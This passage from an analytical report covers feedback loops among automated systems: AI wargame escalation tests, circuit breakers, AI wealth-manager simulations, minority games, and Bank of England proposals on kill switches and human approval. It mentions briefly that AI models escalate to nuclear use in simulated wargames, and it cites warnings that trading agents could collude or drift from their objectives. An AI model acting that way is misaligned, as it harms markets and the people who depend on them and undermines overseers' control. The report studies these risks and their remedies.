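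League and Dawson propose several hundred runs of one scenario with one model, varying whether the players are given set goals and whether they choose their actions from a menu. This would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the model. It would not isolate the effect of feedback, because the opponent could react in every version.

Researchers could isolate the effect of feedback by having each model play the same scenario against a scripted opponent that repeats one moderate action whatever the model does. If a model still escalates to nuclear use, feedback is not necessary for its escalation. If two models escalate against each other but not against the script, their interaction is responsible, as it was for the two Amazon sellers.

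A second test could estimate the loop gain. Researchers would secretly raise one side's action by a step or two on randomly chosen turns, then measure how much the opponent's next move changed. If each side responded to a two-step rise by going one step higher than it otherwise would have, each reaction would have a strength of 0.5. The loop gain would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the disturbance would soon fade, even in a game where both sides were already using nuclear weapons.

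Payne's accidents come close to this experiment, because chance decided when they happened. Their probability depended on how risky the model judged the situation, so researchers would have to compare each accident with turns on which a model chose the same action and judged the risk equal. With only 46 accident turns across three models and seven scenarios, the estimate would be rough.

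## What breaks these loops, and at what cost?

Once a loop's gain has been measured, the most direct remedy is to lower it. Other remedies slow the loop down, make its systems less alike, or find the loop before anyone depends on it. Each has drawbacks, and a badly designed one can set off the selling or overload it is meant to prevent.

### Lowering the gain

Limits on borrowing by funds reduce forced selling. Funds that keep their leverage at 3 sell half as much as funds that keep it at 5 after the same loss, so the loop gain is half as large.

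Limiting leverage lowers the funds' profits. If their investments return 4 percentage points more than the borrowing rate, the funds earn 20 points above that rate on their equity at a leverage of 5, but only 12 at a leverage of 3. A fund with assets of 100 and equity of 20 would have to sell 40 of its assets to meet the new limit of 3, so a regulator who imposed it during a crisis would cause the forced selling that the limit is supposed to prevent.

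The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and follow similar strategies. Market intelligence suggests that their selling contributed to a recent rise in French bond yields, although little of the disturbance spread to other markets.

A cap on the size of an action works differently, because it has no effect until the action reaches the cap. Kohli tested one in the simulation of AI wealth managers, which trade 20 large American shares for many clients and control 5 percent of the market. When the agents' combined trading passed 20 percent of normal daily volume, the cap limited it to 10 percent. Kohli measured how far the agents pushed the market down over five days, and took the level exceeded in only the worst 1 percent of periods. The cap reduced this "tail liquidation" by 35 percent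 and was in force on about 15 percent of days. Halving both limits increased the reduction to 59 percent, but the cap was then in force on more than half of all days, so it was no longer an emergency measure.

Somebody also has to know the agents' combined trading, which no single broker can see. Kohli proposes that each platform contribute an encrypted total, with random noise added to protect clients' privacy. In the simulation with 10 million clients, a cap that used these noisy totals worked as well as one that used exact figures. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise added 23 percentage points to the share of days on which the cap was triggered.

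### Adding time

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed countering the race for speed by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. Orders that arrive between two auctions compete on price, so a firm gains little by being a millisecond faster. But a loop could still repeat 100 times in ten seconds, so these auctions would reduce sniping without giving overseers time to act.

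Trading halts give people time to act. The United States introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the 1987 crash, as a presidential task force had recommended. Under the current rule, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. If it falls 20 percent, the market closes for the day.

Single-stock breakers came after the Flash Crash of 2010, when some shares traded at one cent but the market as a whole never fell far enough to trigger a halt. Exchanges now reject trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5 percent in each direction during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

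Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein explained in 1991 how a trading halt could bring buyers back. When prices move very fast, bargain hunters may not place orders because they cannot know what price they will get. A halt gives the exchange time to collect orders and publish the likely price. The five-second pause in 2010 seems to have worked this way.

But a halt does not reduce what anyone has to sell. If funds still exceed their leverage limits when trading resumes and no buyers have arrived, the selling starts again. Investors must still repay loans during a halt, and those who can't sell the halted asset may sell something else. A halt can also fail to start, as it did in Wang and Saxena's simulation.

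Halting one share can also disrupt the pricing of others. On 24 August 2015, single-stock circuit breakers paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. Arbitrageurs normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it owns, but they could not do this reliably when the fund or some of those shares had stopped trading. Some funds fell much further than their holdings did.

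### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts. Their selling makes the halt more likely, which gives others a reason to hurry. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave this "magnet effect" a theoretical basis in 1994.

Suppose an investor needs to sell today. Selling at once costs c, because the sale lowers the price. Waiting for a better price would avoid this cost, but there is a probability h that a halt comes first, and being unable to sell would cost s. The investor should sell at once if

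hs > c

If c is 0.5 percent and s is 5 percent, the investor sells once the probability of a halt exceeds 10 percent. If the halt is short and being stuck costs only 1 percent, the threshold rises to 50 percent. Short halts should therefore lead to less early selling, but they also give buyers less time to arrive.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of a market with optimistic and pessimistic investors. The optimists borrow to buy shares. As a halt approaches, they cut their holdings to be sure they can repay their loans while the market is closed. The breaker narrows the day's price range but makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it.

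Under a rule that took effect in China on 1 January 2016, a 5 percent move in the main share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. Falling prices triggered both halts on 4 January, the second within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the market closed for the day less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

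The two thresholds were only 2 percentage points apart, and Chinese shares had often moved by 5 percent in a day during the previous year. Anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to expect the second. Prices rose the day after the suspension, which suggests that the rule had made the fall worse, but later in January they fell further without the rule.

American evidence is less clear. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Charles Lee, Mark Ready and Paul Seguin compared halts in individual shares with similar price movements that had not led to a halt. On the first full day after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher than after the similar movements, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. These halts did not calm trading, although exchange officials chose when to call them and may have halted shares with unusually important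 news.

The market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded that the halts had calmed the market and found no significant magnet effect. But three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, which left traders almost no time to rush to sell before trading stopped. On 16 March the index fell further after the halt and closed 12 percent down. March 2020 is therefore weak evidence against the magnet effect, and it does not show what would have happened without the halts.

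Overall, the evidence supports short pauses when orders have briefly disappeared, and thresholds far enough from normal price movements that traders seldom have to think about them. The evidence for long halts is much weaker when investors have a lasting reason to sell.

### Making the systems less alike

Kohli's simulation compares several ways of making AI wealth managers act less alike. Half of the agents follow a rule to sell shares when prices become more volatile, and 30 percent follow a rule to halve a client's shareholding after a 15 percent loss. The results below compare the same simulated market with and without each change.

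| Change | Tail liquidation | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers instead of one dominant one | +0.2% | None measurable |
| Carrying out each trade over five days | −24% | Lower trading costs for clients |
| Varying the risk rules | −52% | None measurable |
| Capping the agents' combined trading | −35% | Cap in force on 15% of days |
| Slower trades, varied rules and cap together | −63% | Cap in force on 0.7% of days |

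Varying the rules means giving agents different volatility targets, loss limits and periods for measuring volatility. This keeps all the safeguards but makes them act at different times, as the 16 switch-off frequencies do in Germany's 50.2 hertz retrofit.

The best remedy depends on the rule that triggers selling. When every agent sold in response to volatility, varying the rules cut tail liquidation by 65 percent, while slower trading cut it by only 19 percent. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading cut it by 34 percent, while varying the rules had no clear effect. Volatility is a shared signal, so agents that trade more slowly still respond to it in the same way. Clients' losses already differ because they own different amounts of shares, so varying the loss limits adds little.

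Staggering sales has limits, since each sale lowers the price for those who have not yet sold. It helps in the simulation because the market gradually absorbs earlier sales before the next ones arrive. The loop gain is also low, at an estimated 0.06 even in a harsher version where every agent followed a risk rule and price impact did not weaken as sales grew. Kohli's remedies therefore mainly reduce a large, simultaneous first round of sales. The simulation provides little evidence about whether they could stop a loop with a gain near 1.

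The 0.2 percent figure for model providers depends on the simulation's assumption that agents' opinions mostly move money between shares. An agent that likes one company buys its shares and sells another's, so even a thousand agents with the same opinion barely change the total amount invested in shares. In the simulation, agents leave the market together because of their risk rules. If AI advisers instead formed opinions about whether to own shares at all, as Wang and Saxena's agents did when they sold everything after one headline, similar models could cause a market-wide fall.

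In Kohli's test with false information, the market fell further when the faulty provider had more clients. Giving every agent a pessimistic error for five days lowered the market by 1.22 percent. The same error lowered it by 1.05 percent when it came from one provider with 80 percent of the clients, but by only 0.19 percent when it came from one of ten equal providers. Using many providers therefore helps protect against the failure of one of them, but not against an error they all share.

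Adding random noise to each agent's opinions was the worst remedy. At the highest noise level, tail liquidation rose by 12 percent and clients lost the equivalent of 2.3 percentage points of return a year, largely because the agents traded so often.

The agents in Kohli's single-author study are simple rules calibrated to data on language models, and no arbitrageurs trade against them. The combined remedy reduced tail liquidation by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, so the result is fairly robust within this type of model. The claim that clients pay nothing is less certain. In those tests, the remedy's estimated effect on clients ranged from a loss of about 1 percentage point a year to a gain of 2.7, and no estimate was clearly different from zero. An average can also hide losses for some clients, since those whose rules trigger last may sell at the lowest prices.

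### The El Farol problem and the minority game

Varying people's forecasts can prevent them from all doing the same thing, but it does not guarantee that the right number will act. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this problem in 1994 with El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In his example, 100 people decide each week whether to go, and they enjoy it only if no more than 60 turn up. They cannot consult each other and know only past attendance.

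No shared forecast can be right, because if everyone expects 30 people at the bar, all 100 go, and if everyone expects 90, nobody does. In Arthur's simulation, each person had several forecasting rules and used the one that had worked best so far. Attendance kept fluctuating but averaged about 60, because people's forecasts differed, so some went and others stayed home.

Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game in 1997. Each round, an odd number of players choose between two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each player has a few fixed strategies for choosing a side based on the last few winning sides, and uses whichever strategy would have won most often so far.

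If 101 players chose by tossing coins, the number on one side would have a standard deviation of about 5. When players have very short memories, the number varies more, because there are few distinct strategies and many players use the same one. With a memory of about five rounds and two strategies each, it varies less than with coin tossing, because groups that follow a strategy partly cancel out groups that follow its opposite. With much longer memories, it varies about as much as with coin tossing. More information and learning can therefore reduce crowding or increase it.

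### When diversity makes overload worse

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) uses a version of this game with seven agents that share a resource, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, an agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. Agents that try gain a point if demand is within the capacity C and lose one if demand exceeds it. The scoring is reversed for agents that hold back.

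The agents use six small language models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters; one model appears twice. Each model sees recent demand as a list of digits and predicts the next one. From this prediction, the program calculates the probability f that demand will be within capacity. An agent with disposition p then tries to use the resource with probability

pf + (1 − p)(1 − f)

An agent with a p of 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with a p of 0 does the opposite. In some versions, agents learn by adjusting p. In the most elaborate versions, they also form groups with similar dispositions.

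When capacity was below 4, diverse models that learned overloaded the resource more often than the simplest population did. At a capacity of 4 or more, the diverse models did best, with almost no overload when capacity was high. Forming groups reduced overload by about 12 percentage points at a capacity of 2 but usually increased it when the resource was plentiful. Identical models that learned did worst under scarcity because they could all move together.

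The simplest population did best under scarcity. Its agents used no language model forecasts. Each independently tried to use the resource with probability C/7, so average demand equalled the capacity, C. The other agents were never told the capacity, so this was not a fair comparison of simple and sophisticated agents.

The other agents' dispositions started at evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so for every agent that followed its forecast, another did the opposite. If all the models made the same forecast, average demand would be 3.5, the same as for seven fair coins, whatever the forecast or capacity. The table gives the probability of overload for the matched and fair coins, calculated from the binomial distribution.

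| Capacity | Each agent tries with probability C/7 | Each agent tries with probability 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

Fair coins do worse than matched coins at capacities up to 3 and better from 4, where Johnson's results also cross over. At a capacity of 1, the most elaborate AI population overloaded the resource in 91.5 percent of rounds, close to the 94 percent for fair coins. Much of the main result may therefore come from demand staying near half the population's size, rather than from intelligence or diversity as such.

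Low overload also has drawbacks that the score leaves out. At a capacity of 5, an average demand of 3.5 leaves a good part of the resource unused. At a capacity of 1, the agents that "won" did so mostly by not using a resource that the others had overloaded. If the resource were a car charger, their owners' cars would still be uncharged.

Johnson recommends identical cheap software for seven cars sharing two charging points, and diverse models that learn for seven cars sharing five. A simpler reading is that the cars need to know how many charging points there are. A booking system would avoid overload altogether. Where one isn't possible, each car's software can decide at random whether to try to charge, at a rate suited to the number of charging points. Network engineers do something similar when they add random delays to retries.

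Agents with their own goals might not keep to that rate. If the capacity is 2 and each of the other six agents tries with probability 2/7, an agent that tries wins in 45 percent of rounds, and one that holds back wins in 23 percent. Each agent therefore has a reason to try more often, and if they all do, the resource overloads more often.

Larger models do not necessarily solve the problem. Johnson reports that in a related experiment with GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the more capable models did worse. All three are well behind current models, and an agent that could find out the capacity or negotiate with the others would face a different problem from the one tested.

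### Testing systems together

Joint testing can reveal a loop before it does damage, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty trading programs make 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and more than a million groups of all sizes. Testing only the pairs would take less work but could miss the problem, since five systems can escalate even when every pair is stable.

As a cheaper test, a developer could put its system in a simulated market with many copies of itself and add more until the market becomes unstable. This would give an estimate of the system's safe market share, but it would not show how the system interacts with competitors' programs, which their owners keep secret. A regulator could run everyone's programs in a closed environment, but firms would have to trust the regulator with their most valuable code and send it every update.

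Tests can also create a shared weakness. If every firm adjusts its system to pass the same simulated crisis, the systems may become more alike and fail together in a different crisis. Varying the scenarios reduces this risk but makes the results harder to compare.

### The Bank of England's proposals

The Bank of England has begun to look for several of these kinds of remedy. In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech on 30 June, its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, said that trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that respond alike to the same trigger could then amplify volatility, especially if they drift from their original objectives.

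The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of AI agents cause herding. Breeden wants this work to explore whether markets that use AI agents are resilient enough, whether the agents' objectives could include public policy goals, and whether markets need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The Bank has not adopted any of these ideas as rules.

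Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, describes Breeden's speech as a potential change of approach, after years in which the Bank had insisted existing rules were sufficient. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused the Bank of a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank rejected this, pointing to its simulations and scenario analysis, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But in its reply to the committee, it accepted that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly" (Bank of England).

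In a speech on 11 November called *Principals and Agents*, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Hall had raised similar concerns in May 2024 and warned that heads of trading would be responsible if something went wrong (Global Trading, *Monsters in the deep?*). Later in November, the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

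A market-wide kill switch would remove buyers as well as sellers. In the simple market model where traders agreed on a share's value, switching off half of them would leave a pricing error about four times as large after five rounds. The switch helps if the agents are faulty but does harm if they are correcting the price, and regulators might have only seconds to find out which. If traders could see that the switch was about to operate, it could also produce a magnet effect.

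An agent given a public policy goal, such as buying in a crisis to support the market, may lose its owner money. Firms therefore have a reason to weaken that goal unless their competitors must also keep it. If every firm keeps it, the goal becomes another common rule, and agents with the same loss limit would all stop buying at the same moment.

### When does human approval help?

Breeden considers it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes, and suggests that more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability may be needed. For example, if an agent proposes 600 trades an hour and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one, that person can check only 120 an hour. The firm must then hire four more people, let 80 percent of the trades through unchecked, or slow the agent down.

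Human approval lowers a loop's gain only if reviewers sometimes refuse. Suppose two systems each respond to the other's action with one 1.1 times as strong, giving a loop gain of 1.21. If reviewers on both sides reject 2 percent of responses at random, the average gain is still 1.16. If they reject 20 percent, it falls to 0.77 and the escalation dies out. The operator who approved the Patriot missile launch at a friendly jet in 2003 added a delay but did not correct the mistake.

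People are most useful when they have information the system lacks, as Petrov did when he doubted the missile warning in 1983. A reviewer who sees only the system's summary of its data and recommendation has little basis for disagreeing.

Delay alone helps when the loop has only two sides. If one side takes a minute to approve each response, every round trip takes at least a minute, however fast the other side is. In a market with thousands of traders, a firm that requires approval bears the cost of selling late but hardly slows the market, because the others can keep reacting to each other.

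Delay does harm when the delayed action would have corrected the problem. In the Iberian blackout, for example, operators had no time to switch on the remaining shunt reactors by hand. Requiring approval for emergency braking or for cutting off a faulty power line would be dangerous for the same reason.

Approval therefore makes most sense for actions that are rare, hard to reverse and slow enough to check, such as a bank's decision to withdraw all its money from another bank. For faster loops, people can set limits in advance, let an automatic breaker stop the activity, and decide when it should resume, as AWS engineers did with automatic failover in October 2025.
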